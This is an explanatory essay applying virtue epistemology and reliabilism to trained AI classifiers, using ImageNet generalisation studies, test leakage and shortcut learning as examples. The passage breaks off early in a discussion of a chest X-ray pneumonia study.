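# Whether a Trained AI System's Reliable Grasp of Truth Can Be Credited to the System

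## What it means to credit a system with getting things right

A trained AI system can give thousands of true answers in a row, but one can't tell why from the record alone. The system may have an ability to get the answers right, or it may just happen to suit the conditions in which its makers trained and tested it. Philosophers have worked on the human version of this problem since Plato, who asked why knowing the road to Larissa is better than having a true opinion about it, when either will get a traveller there. Much of the recent work belongs to virtue epistemology, a family of theories that explain knowledge by the knower's abilities or character. On these theories, a success is creditable to a person when that person's ability sufficiently explains it, and one can hold a machine to the same standard.

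In a hypothetical water plant, a camera takes hourly photographs of a valve with a long red handle. Two models use the pictures to report whether the valve is open or closed. One, the handle model, has learned to detect the angle of the handle. The other, the daylight model, has learned to tell day from night. This worked in training because the operators opened the valve every morning and closed it every evening during the weeks when the engineers collected the pictures. Over the following month, the two models give identical reports, all of them true. It is natural to say that the handle model got things right and that the daylight model was lucky the operators kept to their schedule. Since the reports are the same, the question is what else distinguishes the two models.

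### How a model comes by its answers

A model of this kind is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, which engineers call weights. It takes in a picture as a list of numbers, combines them with the weights, and produces an answer. At the start the weights are random and the answers are useless. The engineers then run the model on a large set of training examples, which here are pictures that someone has labelled "open" or "closed". After each batch, a program measures how far the answers are from the labels, calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower that error, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, a weight *w* becomes *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error and η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this thousands or millions of times, until the error is small.

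Before training starts, the engineers set aside some of the labelled pictures. Because this held-out set is not used to adjust the weights, testing the model on it shows whether the model has merely memorised its training pictures. If the score is good, the engineers usually freeze the weights and put the model to use. Large language models, which produce text, go through the same loop, but their task is to predict the next piece of a passage. They are then trained further on answers that people or other programs have graded.

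The error *L* depends only on the model's answers and the labels, not on how the model reaches those answers. Where daylight predicts the label perfectly, a model that uses the sky and a model that uses the handle have the same error, so a low error is no evidence for one over the other. The held-out test usually doesn't separate them either, because its pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures and share their statistical pattern, the training distribution. The operators' timetable therefore holds there too. The daylight model will go wrong only when the operators change shifts, or when someone shuts the valve at noon for a repair. Engineers call such a difference between the training cases and later ones a distribution shift.

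The test measures reliability, the proportion of correct outputs over a stated range of conditions. Some theories of knowledge require little more than that. In the simplest version, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*, someone knows a thing if and only if they believe it, it is true, and the belief came from a reliable process. Both models pass over the month in question. We can tell them apart only by widening the range beyond the conditions that came up, and it is hard to know how far to widen it.

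### Tracking the truth and being safe from error

Robert Nozick's proposal was to look at what would have happened if the facts had been different. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, a text abridged from his book of 1981, begins with the requirements that a statement *p* is true and that a person S believes it. He then adds two more:

- If *p* were not true, S would not believe that *p*.
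- If *p* were true, S would believe that *p*.

Both conditions concern only situations close to the actual one. The condition about falsehood holds if S does not believe *p* in the closest situations where *p* is false. When both conditions hold, Nozick says the belief tracks the truth.

The condition about truth adds something even when *p* is true and S believes it, because S might easily have failed to believe it. In Nozick's example, a man floats in a tank while psychologists stimulate his brain and happen to give him the belief that he is floating in a tank. He meets the condition about falsehood, because he would not have had that belief if he had not been in the tank. But the psychologists could as easily have given him the opposite belief, and he would have held it just as firmly, so he doesn't know that he is in the tank even though he is right. Nozick also uses a story from Gilbert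 Harman, in which newspapers correctly report a dictator's death and then all falsely deny it. One reader misses the denials and goes on believing the truth, but he would have changed his mind like everybody else if he had seen them.

The test distinguishes the two models once "believes" is replaced with "reports". When the valve is open at noon, both models correctly report "open". If the valve had been closed, the handle would have been at a different angle and the handle model would have reported "closed", but the daylight model would still have reported "open". Truth-tracking, in the sense that matters for machines, means producing true outputs that would have been different if the truth had been different.

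Many philosophers nonetheless think that the condition about falsehood, usually known as sensitivity, is too strong. In *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, Pritchard (2012) describes Ernie, who drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his block of flats and a few minutes later believes that it is in the basement. Surely he knows this, even though he would have believed the same thing if the bag had caught on something at the third floor. Sensitivity also doesn't work for mathematics. Because 12 × 13 is 156 in every possible situation, we can't ask what someone would have believed if it were not.

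The usual replacement is safety. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, its defenders commonly hold that someone knows a thing only if they could not easily have believed it falsely. They generally hold the method of forming the belief fixed, but disagree about how much error to allow. Timothy Williamson allows none in any close situation, while Pritchard allows a little in the least close of these situations. Ernie's belief is safe so long as the chute is in good order, but if the bag only just missed a snag, his belief is unsafe and we are no longer inclined to say that he knows.

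Safety and sensitivity differ in which situations they cover. Sensitivity depends on what S believes in the nearest situation in which *p* is false, however remote that situation is. Safety depends on whether S believes anything false in situations close to the actual one. Suppose the plant replaces its operators with a timer, with two backups, that opens the valve at dawn and shuts it at dusk. The daylight model's noon report of "open" is now safe, because the valve is open at noon in every nearby situation. It is still insensitive, because the model would report "open" even if the valve were shut. A belief can also be sensitive but unsafe, as in an example of Alvin Goldman's. Mary takes her temperature with a bad thermometer, which happens to show her true temperature of 38°C. In the nearest situation where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief, so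 her actual belief counts as sensitive. It is unsafe because the thermometer misleads her in other nearby situations.

Neither condition is the same as a high success rate. Pritchard describes Lottie, who holds one ticket in a huge lottery and concludes from the odds alone, after the draw but before hearing the result, that she has lost. She is right, and was almost certain to be, but most people deny that she knows it. She would know if she read the result in a decent newspaper, even though newspapers misprint numbers more often than any particular ticket wins. Pritchard's explanation is that very little about the world would have to change for her ticket to win, whereas a good deal would have to change for a careful paper to print the wrong result. A program that labeled every ticket a loser would score very well on a test, but its answers would have the same defect as Lottie's belief.

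The safety condition also needs a small repair for mathematics. Pritchard's Mathema works out 12 × 13 on a calculator that, unknown to him, is producing random numbers, and it shows 156. His belief that 12 × 13 = 156 could not have been false, so on a crude reading it is perfectly safe. Pritchard therefore counts the errors that the same method would have produced about other propositions. For example, the calculator might have shown 161 on the next key press, and Mathema would then have formed a false belief.

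Neither condition refers to the believer's ability. Pritchard illustrates this with another thermometer, one that fluctuates at random. Temp uses it to read the temperature of his room, while a hidden helper adjusts the heating so that the air always matches the reading. Temp is never wrong and could not easily be wrong, but only because of the helper. Pritchard explains that conditions of this sort require beliefs and facts to match across a range of situations, without specifying whether the beliefs adjust to the facts or the facts to the beliefs. Similarly, a technician at the water plant could watch the daylight model's screen and turn the valve to match each report. Every report would be true and secure, and this would remain so if a device that tosses coins replaced the model.

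### Sosa's archer

Ernest Sosa starts from the performer instead. In *Knowing full well*, Sosa (2008) judges an archer's shot in three ways. It is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits the target because of the skill, so that the success manifests the archer's competence. A shot can be accurate and adroit without being apt. Suppose a gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and a second gust blows it back, so that it hits the bull's-eye. The shot was skilful, since the arrow left the bow at an angle and speed that would have taken it there in ordinary weather, but the skill is not why it hit. Sosa treats a belief as a performance that aims at truth, and knowledge as apt belief.

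Credit then depends on what counts as a competence. Sosa defines a competence, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, as a disposition that is based in the one who has it and would make success certain or very likely in suitably normal conditions. The hidden helper shows why the basis matters, since Temp's success is perfectly dependable but its basis is the helper. An internal basis is not quite enough, though. Pritchard describes a man whose brain lesion has one odd symptom, the belief that he has a brain lesion. The belief is bound to be true and its cause is internal, but nobody would call it an ability. Pritchard also requires that a disposition fit in with the rest of the way the person forms beliefs.

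In later work Sosa divides a complete competence into seat, shape and situation. Gómez Alonso (2021), in *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences*, describes these as the innermost competence, the agent's overall intrinsic state, and the external circumstances that success needs. Sosa's own example, recounted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Explanations*, is driving. A good driver has the skill even when asleep. To drive well she must also be in good shape, and for the complete competence she needs a sound road and decent weather. Sosa wrote about people, but the division applies fairly easily to software. The seat would be the weights and the calculation they belong to. Shape would cover the running system's state, such as whether its memory is intact. The situation, for the handle model, would include a clean lens, enough light to see the handle,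 and a camera that points at the right valve.

The difficulty that matters most for trained models is that the daylight model has a disposition too. Its basis lies in the model's own weights, and it produces true reports nearly all the time wherever valve positions follow daylight. One could therefore say that the model has a competence at reading valves, and that punctual operators are part of its proper situation. Sosa saw that there are endlessly many combinations of seat, shape and situation, and that most of them deserve no special name. His answer, which *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective* traces to a 2010 paper, is that which combinations count as competences depends partly on the conditions under which a community values good performance. For example, people judge eyesight by how well it serves someone who is sober and alert in reasonable light, because that is when they rely on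 it.

This answer gives a sensible result for the plant. The main reason to watch a valve is that someone may have left it in the wrong position, and in those cases the daylight model is useless. It is competent at telling day from night but not at reading valves. However, this answer makes a system's abilities depend partly on what people want from it, and two buyers of the same model might want different things. Sosa's theory shares the underlying problem with any theory that appeals to a method or a disposition. Its proponents have to choose how to describe the method or disposition, and the same process can be reliable under one description and hopeless under another. Epistemologists call this the generality problem, and it has no agreed solution. In practice, anyone who claims that a model has an ability has to state the range of conditions they have in mind.

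Sosa also allows that a performance can be apt even when the performer could easily have lacked the competence or the conditions for it. He gives the example of a hunter who has been drinking and shoots on a stormy day. The hunter is still just sober enough to shoot, the wind happens to drop, and he hits his target through skill. Sosa counts the hit as apt, even though it was foolish to shoot.

### Ability as an explanation, and virtue as a motive

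John Greco reaches a similar view by considering explanation. *Knowledge as Credit for True Belief* (2003) argues that when people say that someone knows something, they mean to give that person credit for getting things right. The person must be right because of their own abilities, and Greco uses "because" as it is used in ordinary explanations. His example, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Achieving Knowledge*, is the baseball player Derek Jeter. When Jeter drives a ball hard past the infield, we attribute the hit to his skill at batting. At the water plant, the informative explanation of why the daylight model was right all month is that the operators kept to their timetable. The handle model was right because it reads the handle.

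Ordinary explanations pick out only some causes, depending on what is unusual and who is asking. Police attribute a car crash to speed, while city planners attribute it to the layout of the road, and both may be correct. Greco accepts that whether someone counts as knowing can therefore vary with the context in which the question comes up, which is a real drawback of his view. An engineer who takes the camera and the lighting for granted will see the model's ability as the obvious explanation for its success, but a colleague who has just spent a week getting the lighting right may not.

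Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio, in *The Cake Theory of Credit*, find a common picture behind Sosa's and Greco's views. Responsibility for a success is like a cake divided among competence, luck and other people, and the success is creditable when competence has a large enough slice. They criticize this picture, partly because it assumes that the contributions of very different causes can be compared on a common scale, which philosophers of science have long doubted. The doubt is fair, and it applies to any definition of credit that uses the word "sufficiently". It matters little when a hidden technician does all the work or none, and most when several parties contribute, as in Jennifer Lackey's objection that a visitor who follows a stranger's directions knows the way without having earned much credit for it.

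Linda Zagzebski requires more of a virtue than Sosa or Greco do. In her 1996 book, an intellectual virtue is an excellence of character acquired over time, such as open-mindedness or intellectual courage. It combines a lasting motive to reach the truth with reliable success in reaching it. She objects that reliability by itself adds nothing to a true belief, just as a good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine. On her view, the added value comes from the knower's own virtuous agency. Critics have asked what role the motive plays in simple perception, as when a person opens their eyes and sees a tree. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she replies that even there the person must not be negligent. Philosophers call theories like Sosa's and Greco's virtue reliabilism, and theories like Zagzebski's virtue responsibilism.

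### Gettier cases and other kinds of luck

In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a short article describing people who have a true belief, and good reasons for it, but not knowledge. Philosophers have been building such examples ever since. In one that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from Zagzebski, Mary glances into the living room, sees a man who looks like her husband in his chair, and thinks, "My husband is sitting in the living room." The man is her husband's brother, whom she had no reason to think was in the country. Her husband is dozing in another chair that she can't see from the door. Mary had the bad luck to mistake one man for the other, and her reasonable belief is true only because her husband happened to be in the room too.

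This is intervening luck, the kind that breaks the link between an ability and a success, as the two gusts did in the archer's case. Mary's eyesight and memory for faces work properly and produced her belief, but they are not why it is true. On Sosa's account, her belief is accurate and adroit but not apt. On Greco's account, she is right because of where her husband chose to nap.

The handle model can be in Mary's position. Suppose the camera's bracket slips overnight and leaves it pointing at the next valve along, which is identical and open. The valve it should be watching is open too. The model reads the handle in view correctly and reports "open", which is true. The model has the same weights and works as it did yesterday, but the camera no longer points at the right valve, so this report is not creditable to the model. A model can therefore have an ability and still have individual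 successes that are not creditable to it, which an average score does not show.

Two other kinds of luck leave the link intact. Environmental luck is succeeding through an ability in surroundings where it could easily have failed, as when a driver correctly identifies the one real barn in a county full of fake barn fronts. Acquisition luck is luck in having acquired an ability at all, as when a slightly different batch of training pictures would have turned the handle model into another daylight model. Sosa's example of the drunken hunter suggests that a performance can be apt despite luck of this general sort. Pritchard disagrees about environmental luck, so he requires both safety and ability for knowledge.

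### Credit without praise, and outputs without belief

The word "credit" can misleadingly suggest moral praise. Lackey argued that some knowledge comes too easily for anyone to deserve credit for it, including knowledge people get by being told and innate knowledge, if there is any. Wayne Riggs replied in *Two problems of easy credit* (2009) that she had confused credit as praiseworthiness with credit as attributability. Someone who looks outside and sees that it is raining deserves no praise, but the success is still attributable to them. Sosa points out that a murderer's shot may be an excellent shot, so a success can be attributable to someone even when the act is wrong.

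Credit may not be completely separable from responsibility. Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio take attributability to be a form of responsibility, which is what makes someone a candidate for praise or blame. Riggs writes of success that is attributable to a person *as an agent*. If credit always required responsibility and agency, it would be a category mistake to ask whether a classifier deserves any. Sosa's examples suggest a less demanding notion. In his sense, bridges, thermostats, hearts and puppets all perform well or badly. He thinks it would be quite a stretch to call a puppet an agent, yet he credits the puppet when its good performance flows from its own state and constitution, such as its smooth hinges. One can sensibly look for this less demanding kind of credit in a trained model.

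This is also why we can apply reliabilist accounts to a machine before settling whether machines are conscious. The accounts require a disposition, its basis in the system, a range of normal conditions and a success for the disposition to explain, none of which involves experience. Sosa uses the term "animal knowledge" for the basic kind of knowledge, which amounts to apt belief, and Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *A Virtue Epistemology* explains that people share it with creatures incapable of theorising. The accounts do presuppose an aim, because success requires one. A thermostat and the handle model have aims only in the sense that they have jobs. It is less clear whether the job of a system that learned to continue passages of text is to state truths. To apply Zagzebski's account, by contrast, one would first have to know whether the machine has motives.

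The remaining issue is that Nozick's conditions, safety and Sosa's definition of knowledge all concern belief, and it is disputed whether any AI system believes anything. Sosa's distinction between two kinds of belief helps somewhat. A judgmental belief is a deliberate answer to a question, given with the intention of getting it right through competence. A functional belief is a representation that guides behaviour without such conscious answering, like a walker's sense of where the kerb is. A model is a much better candidate for functional belief, though one would still have to show that a representation inside it guides its behaviour.

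When it is unclear whether a model has beliefs, "output" and "belief-like state" are better terms. An output is the answer the model gives. A belief-like state is an internal state that represents a fact and shapes many different outputs about it, and finding one takes evidence from inside the model. Either can be credited to the model. If the handle model's report is true because the model can read handles, the report is creditable to the model whether or not it has beliefs. The report would count as knowledge only if the model also believed it.

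## An image classifier with a high test score

An image classifier names what a photograph shows. The best-known test comes from ImageNet, a collection of internet photographs that paid workers helped to sort into categories such as goldfish and teapots. The standard version has 1,000 categories, so random guessing would be right for about one picture in a thousand. By 2018 the best models were right for more than four in five. Nobody had written rules for them to tell the categories apart. Whatever they use to distinguish a goldfish from a teapot came from training and is stored in their weights, which makes such a classifier a strong candidate for credit.

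### Otsuka's case for animal knowledge

The philosopher Jun Otsuka makes the case in *Thinking about Statistics* (2023), which pairs four approaches to data with four theories of knowledge. Lin (2024) lists the pairs in *Internalist Reliabilism in Statistics and Machine Learning*. Bayesian statistics goes with internalism, the view that justification depends only on factors within the believer, such as their other beliefs. Classical statistics goes with externalism, which also counts outside facts, such as a method's actual reliability. Model selection goes with pragmatism, and machine learning with virtue epistemology.

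Comparing a classifier with a classical statistical test best shows the appeal of the last pairing. As Otsuka explained in *Why does statistics matter to philosophy?* (2021), such a test gets its authority from low error rates, which statisticians calculate from assumptions about the data. Modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which are very large, layered models. Grote, Genin and Sullivan report in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that no widely accepted mathematical theory explains when and why these networks do well on new data, so engineers examine the particular model that training has produced. The model then seems to have a competence in Sosa's sense, based in its own weights. In a passage quoted in *Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024), Otsuka writes that it would be "hard to deny that they already have some form of animal knowledge". He leaves open whether they have or will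 acquire reflective knowledge.

*Deep Learning and Knowledge* also divides knowledge into two kinds, but replaces animal knowledge with Gilbert Ryle's notion of knowing how. Ryle's example is the wit who makes good jokes but can't explain how to make them. The notion suits machines because it is easier to grant that a classifier knows how to recognise goldfish than that it has beliefs about them. Knowing how is also easy to check. To find out whether someone can play the piano, we ask them to play. This usually works with people because we know roughly what else could produce a good performance. But at the water plant, the daylight model would pass a month-long trial if the operators were punctual, so a trained model's good performance leaves more doubt about what produced it.

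Lin agrees that machine learning aligns with virtue epistemology, but thinks the four approaches have more in common than Otsuka allows. On Lin's reading, classical statisticians assess a method's reliability in every possible world their assumptions allow. Suppose a scientist wants to estimate the share of red marbles in an urn. If she assumes the urn holds exactly 100 marbles, there are 101 possibilities, from no red marbles to 100. If she assumes only that it holds no more than 100, there are many more. Lin calls this internalist reliabilism. The standard is reliability, but the investigators' own assumptions determine the cases in which a method must be reliable.

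The same goes for machine learning. When engineers choose among types of model, they estimate how accurate each would be on new cases after training on a given amount of data. One method is cross-validation, in which they divide the data into parts and train repeatedly, leaving out a different part for testing each time. Since 2020, mathematicians have proved that some versions of cross-validation converge on the right answer for a broad range of models, including neural networks. They had to assume, among other things, that the cases are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. If an engineer doubts that her own pictures meet this assumption, she has little reason to trust the estimate.

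Lin's argument is about when people are justified in calling a model accurate. It does not refute Otsuka's claim about animal knowledge, because a model could have an ability that nobody can recognise. But it affects how a test score could support that claim, because a score is informative only when combined with assumptions about where the pictures came from.

### What 10,000 pictures can establish

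Let *a* be a classifier's true accuracy, meaning its chance of being right about a picture drawn at random from some source. Let *â* be its score on *N* pictures drawn independently from that source. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the two differ by ε or more:

P(|*â* − *a*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2*N*ε²)

With 10,000 pictures, the right-hand side equals 0.05 when ε = √(ln 40 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136. At 95% confidence, the true accuracy is therefore within about 1.4 percentage points of the score, so a model that scores 90% is probably right between 88.6% and 91.4% of the time. Halving the margin takes four times as many pictures. The bound holds for any classifier, regardless of its size or how it works.

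This guarantee is strong, but it has conditions. Grote and colleagues point out that it holds only before anyone samples the test pictures, since an unlucky sample can still mislead. The engineers must also have chosen the model without looking at the test pictures. If they adjust the model after seeing its score and retest it on the same pictures, the model is no longer independent of the test, so strictly speaking a test set can be used only once.

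Above all, the guarantee covers only pictures from the same source. Otsuka connects this limit with David Hume's observation that we can't infer the unobserved from the observed without assuming that nature is uniform. In statistics, the assumption is that the data we have and the data to come share one probability distribution. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* discusses Leibniz's example of how this can fail. The Greeks and Romans always saw day turn to night within twenty-four hours, but they would have been wrong to expect this everywhere, as visitors to the Arctic islands of Nova Zembla later discovered. A million more observations in Rome would have made the Romans more confident without correcting the error.

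### The rebuilt ImageNet test

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, examined how much depends on the source by making a second ImageNet test as similar to the first as they could. They followed the documented search procedure to collect photographs from a similar period on Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied the original pictures. They hired workers through the same online marketplace to check the pictures, and gave them the original instructions. They then drew 10,000 of the pictures that passed and ran classifiers from about a decade of research on the old and new sets.

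Every model did worse on the new pictures, by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model on the old test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an early and influential network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the models finished in almost the same order. The leader dropped to third, the fourth-place model rose to first, and AlexNet stayed in 64th. A straight line fit the results well, with new accuracy equal to about 1.11 times old accuracy, minus 20.2 points.

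To find the cause, Recht and colleagues divided the change in error into three parts. If *S* and *S*′ are the old and new test sets, *D* and *D*′ the distributions behind them, and *L* the error on each, then

*L*(*S*) − *L*(*S*′) = [*L*(*S*) − *L*(*D*)] + [*L*(*D*) − *L*(*D*′)] + [*L*(*D*′) − *L*(*S*′)]

The last bracket is the random sampling error in the new test, which for 10,000 pictures is at most about one point either way and can't explain an eleven-point drop. The first bracket measures how far researchers had fitted their models to the old test by reusing it for nearly ten years. If that were the main cause, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most rounds of tuning, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. This leaves the middle bracket, a difference between the two distributions. The new pictures were slightly harder, and scores returned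 to almost exactly their original level on a version of the new test made from only the easiest pictures in the pool.

The models' stable ranking is good evidence that they have some ability. If high scores had come from a lucky match with particular test pictures, the ranking should have changed a lot on new pictures, but it hardly changed. A model that picks the right category out of 1,000 about 72% of the time is also doing far better than guessing. However, the experiment can't rule out a lucky match with Flickr photographs in general. If people on Flickr tend to photograph goldfish in the same sort of bowl, a model that relied on the bowl would do well on both tests.

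It also matters whether the new pictures fall within the conditions in which a competent classifier should succeed. A person with good eyesight may fail to recognise a goldfish in the dark, and we don't think worse of their eyesight. But the new pictures were ordinary photographs in which workers following the original instructions had recognised the object, so the models' errors can't be blamed on poor conditions. The models seem to have had less of the ability than their scores suggested. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), which still uses the rebuilt test, divides accuracy on shifted pictures by accuracy on the original kind and treats the result as the share of a model's skill that survives. By that measure, about 87% of the best 2018 model's skill survived, and about 78% of AlexNet's.

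### Newer models on stranger pictures

Researchers have since trained vision models on enormous collections of pictures from the web, which makes distribution shift harder to test. An older test, ImageNet-C, adds noise, blur and similar damage to ImageNet pictures, which was new to models trained only on clean ones. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a web collection used for training, and easily found pictures with the same kinds of damage. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore show only that a model was trained on similarly damaged pictures.

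They responded by inventing six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures with matching colours, another covers it with circles and stars, and a third brightens and darkens alternate squares in a chessboard pattern. They tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models released in 2024. In a darkened laboratory, 19 people sorted the same kinds of pictures into 16 broad categories such as dog, boat and chair, with 2.5 seconds to look at each one. The best models matched or beat the best people, whereas people had done better in earlier studies. But accuracy varied widely between models. Among nine trained on the same web collection, the standard deviation was about 27 percentage points, compared with about 10 on the older tests.

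This is better evidence of ability than any score on familiar pictures, because practice with the test's own distortions can't account for it. But it doesn't show that current models can cope with every kind of change. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined how nine kinds of everyday edits, such as compressing a file or adjusting its brightness, affect six large models from OpenAI and Meta that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. The models were generally not robust. The edits changed the numbers and lowered the accuracy of classifiers that relied on them. So a model's success under one kind of change is a poor guide to its success under another, even when the second looks much milder to a person. Further training made the models more robust without making them less useful.

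### What it means for a model to try

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer a way to decide which successes count as evidence of a capability. They imagine Kevin, who reliably tells Ming vases from forgeries but may still lack the ability to detect forgeries. He might have seen all these vases before and memorised the answers. He might be separating battered vases from well-kept ones in a collection where the forgeries happen to be battered. If there are only a few vases, he might just be making lucky guesses.

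Their remedy adapts an old philosophical analysis on which a person can do something if they would succeed were they to try. A model has a capability, on their account, when there are some background conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". They don't suppose that the model has a will. A model tries to do a task, in their sense, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. As a practical test they propose changing the input and watching the output:

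- The output should change when the change to the input matters to the task.
- The output should stay the same when the change does not matter to the task.

Their example is a language model that answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the sign. Now suppose the user has first told the model to answer 57 to every question. The answer is still correct, but it won't change when the numbers do, so the model is following an instruction and not trying to add. To measure an ability, evaluators discard outputs like this and calculate how often the model is right in the rest. The rest may include wrong answers, since a model can try and fail.

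One could test the ImageNet classifier this way with a photograph of a goldfish in a bowl on a kitchen table. Replacing the fish with a small teapot should change the output, while replacing the kitchen with a garden should not. If the output depends on the bowl instead, the classifier was not recognising the fish, and its correct answers about goldfish are like Kevin's about battered forgeries. One can't detect this from an ordinary test score, because in ordinary photographs the object and its surroundings change together. The distortions in LAION-C and Liu and colleagues' edits provide half of the test, since they alter a picture without altering what it shows. The other half requires pictures in which only the object changes.

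Harding and Sharadin acknowledge several of the account's limits. Behaviour never fully settles which explanation is best, and sometimes one has to look inside the model. They also consider only changes the model could meet where people will use it. If Kevin works for an auctioneer who only shows him vases he has memorised, they are willing to say he has an ability specific to that job. By the same reasoning, the daylight model has the ability to read valves at any plant with punctual operators. That standard is too generous for deciding whether the model deserves credit.

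### Temp's helper and the leaked test set

In Pritchard's example, Temp relies on a thermometer that gives random readings, and a hidden helper adjusts the room's temperature to match them. Simply comparing the readings with the room's temperature would reveal no errors. Harding and Sharadin's test gives a different result. If someone opens a window, the room cools but the reading doesn't respond, and the helper soon brings the room back to the temperature shown. The thermometer is insensitive to the temperature it is supposed to measure, so Temp gets no credit for being right.

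A classifier could also have such a helper, an assistant who deletes every test picture the model gets wrong before anyone computes the score. A model that answered at random would then score 100%, as long as it guessed a few pictures right. The makers of the ImageNet tests did not choose pictures to suit any model's answers. But when Recht and colleagues kept only easy pictures, which is a milder form of selection, scores rose by about eleven points and returned to their old level. Those points come from the choice of pictures, so they cannot be credited to the models.

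Leakage, in which test pictures and their answers end up in the training data, looks like a similar case. Again, the high score doesn't show that the model has the ability in question. Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies, because the model is not independent of the test. This kind of problem occurs in practice. Harding and Sharadin cite a study which found that GPT-4, a language model, had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

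Temp's helper, however, changes the world to fit the belief, whereas training on a leaked test changes the model to fit the answers. The training gives the model a lasting ability, stored in its weights, to recognise pictures it has seen and recall their labels. That ability explains its success on the leaked pictures, so the model deserves credit for remembering them but not for recognising goldfish. Similarly, Kevin's perfect record with memorised vases is no evidence that he can detect a forgery. Leakage is therefore more like the case of the daylight model than Temp's, since the model has an ability but not the one its score seems to show.

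In practice, a high score often reflects both memory and skill. A good classifier may have seen a tenth of the test pictures during training but be able to recognise most of those anyway. When it labels one of them correctly, it may be using memory or skill, and the score doesn't show which. Testing it on new pictures does, as in the rebuilt ImageNet test, which could have exposed memorised answers as well as excessive tuning.

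Training on the test answers is also different from training on the same kind of picture. A model that recognises new blurred photographs after training on thousands of others has learned to handle blur, as a driver learns to handle ice by driving on it. Its success is as creditable as any other, though its makers can't claim that it would have managed without the practice.

### Rare and egregious errors

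The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that a model's reliability depends on the kind of errors it makes as well as how often it is right. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* illustrates the argument with a face-recognition program that police use to identify suspects. The program has an excellent record, and then it places an innocent person at the scene of a crime. This mistake barely changes its success rate, but Humphreys held that a single error can be so egregious that we should stop calling the program reliable. He compared such a program to a person whose blunders make us doubt that they know what they are talking about.

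A high test score is only weak evidence that a classifier doesn't make such errors. If a particular error never occurs in 10,000 independent test pictures, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A service that handles a million pictures a day could therefore make that error up to about 300 times a day.

Durán takes the challenge seriously but thinks reliabilism can survive it. He separates random errors from systematic ones. He calls a random error, such as a one-off fault in a calculation, epistemic bad luck. It resembles a wrong guess by a student who understands the subject. To tell them apart, he proposes running the program again under similar conditions. If the same egregious error comes back, it is very unlikely to be bad luck.

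For systematic errors, Durán looks at people's grounds for trusting the program. These may be good only within limits, as when a face-recognition program that works on bare faces fails once people start wearing surgical masks. They may also be entirely wrong. His example is a network that supposedly identified criminals from photographs of their faces with about 95% accuracy, although nothing in it reflected any understanding of what crime is or what causes it. Or an important check may be missing. A program called NarxCare flagged a patient as a likely drug abuser because nobody had accounted for her pets' prescriptions being listed under her name.

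The proposal to run the program again works less well for a classifier than for a person. A classifier with frozen weights normally gives the same answer for the same picture, so it would repeat nearly all of its errors. Varying the picture slightly and checking whether the error persists would be more informative. Durán's handling of systematic errors is more convincing, but it amounts to a partial concession to Humphreys, because it makes the program's record only one of several grounds for calling it reliable.

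For the narrower question of credit, the severity of an error matters only when it is evidence about the disposition behind the successes. A surgeon and a typist may slip equally often, and the surgeon's slips do far more harm, but this doesn't make the surgeon less skilled. The first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself less than a minute after launch because a number in its guidance software was too large for the space allotted to it. The engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked at that rocket's speeds. The software still deserves credit for the Ariane 4 flights, but the accident showed that its ability ended at a limit nobody had checked.

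Other errors do cast doubt on earlier successes. In a well-known case that Otsuka discusses, researchers altered a picture of a panda by adding noise too faint for people to notice, and the model classified it as a gibbon. He suggests that the pattern the model uses may be quite different from the one people call "panda", even if the two have agreed on every picture so far. If so, the model's earlier answers about pandas were right because the two patterns coincide in ordinary photographs. The model may still deserve credit for those answers, provided that the patterns coincide reliably in photographs generally and not just in one collection. But its ability is then limited to recognising pandas in pictures that nobody has tampered with, and anyone relying on it where people have a motive to tamper needs separate evidence.

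## A chest X-ray classifier that recognised the hospital

Medical researchers have built real classifiers with much the same fault as the imaginary daylight model at the water plant. They call this fault shortcut learning. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about, as daylight was for the valve. One of the best-documented examples involves pneumonia, a lung infection that doctors look for on chest X-rays.

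### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays from NIH, from Mount Sinai and from both combined, and kept the Indiana X-rays for testing.

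The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays, compared with 1.2% of NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff used for inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's labels were also more inclusive, because the program that extracted them from radiologists' reports counted pneumonia even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

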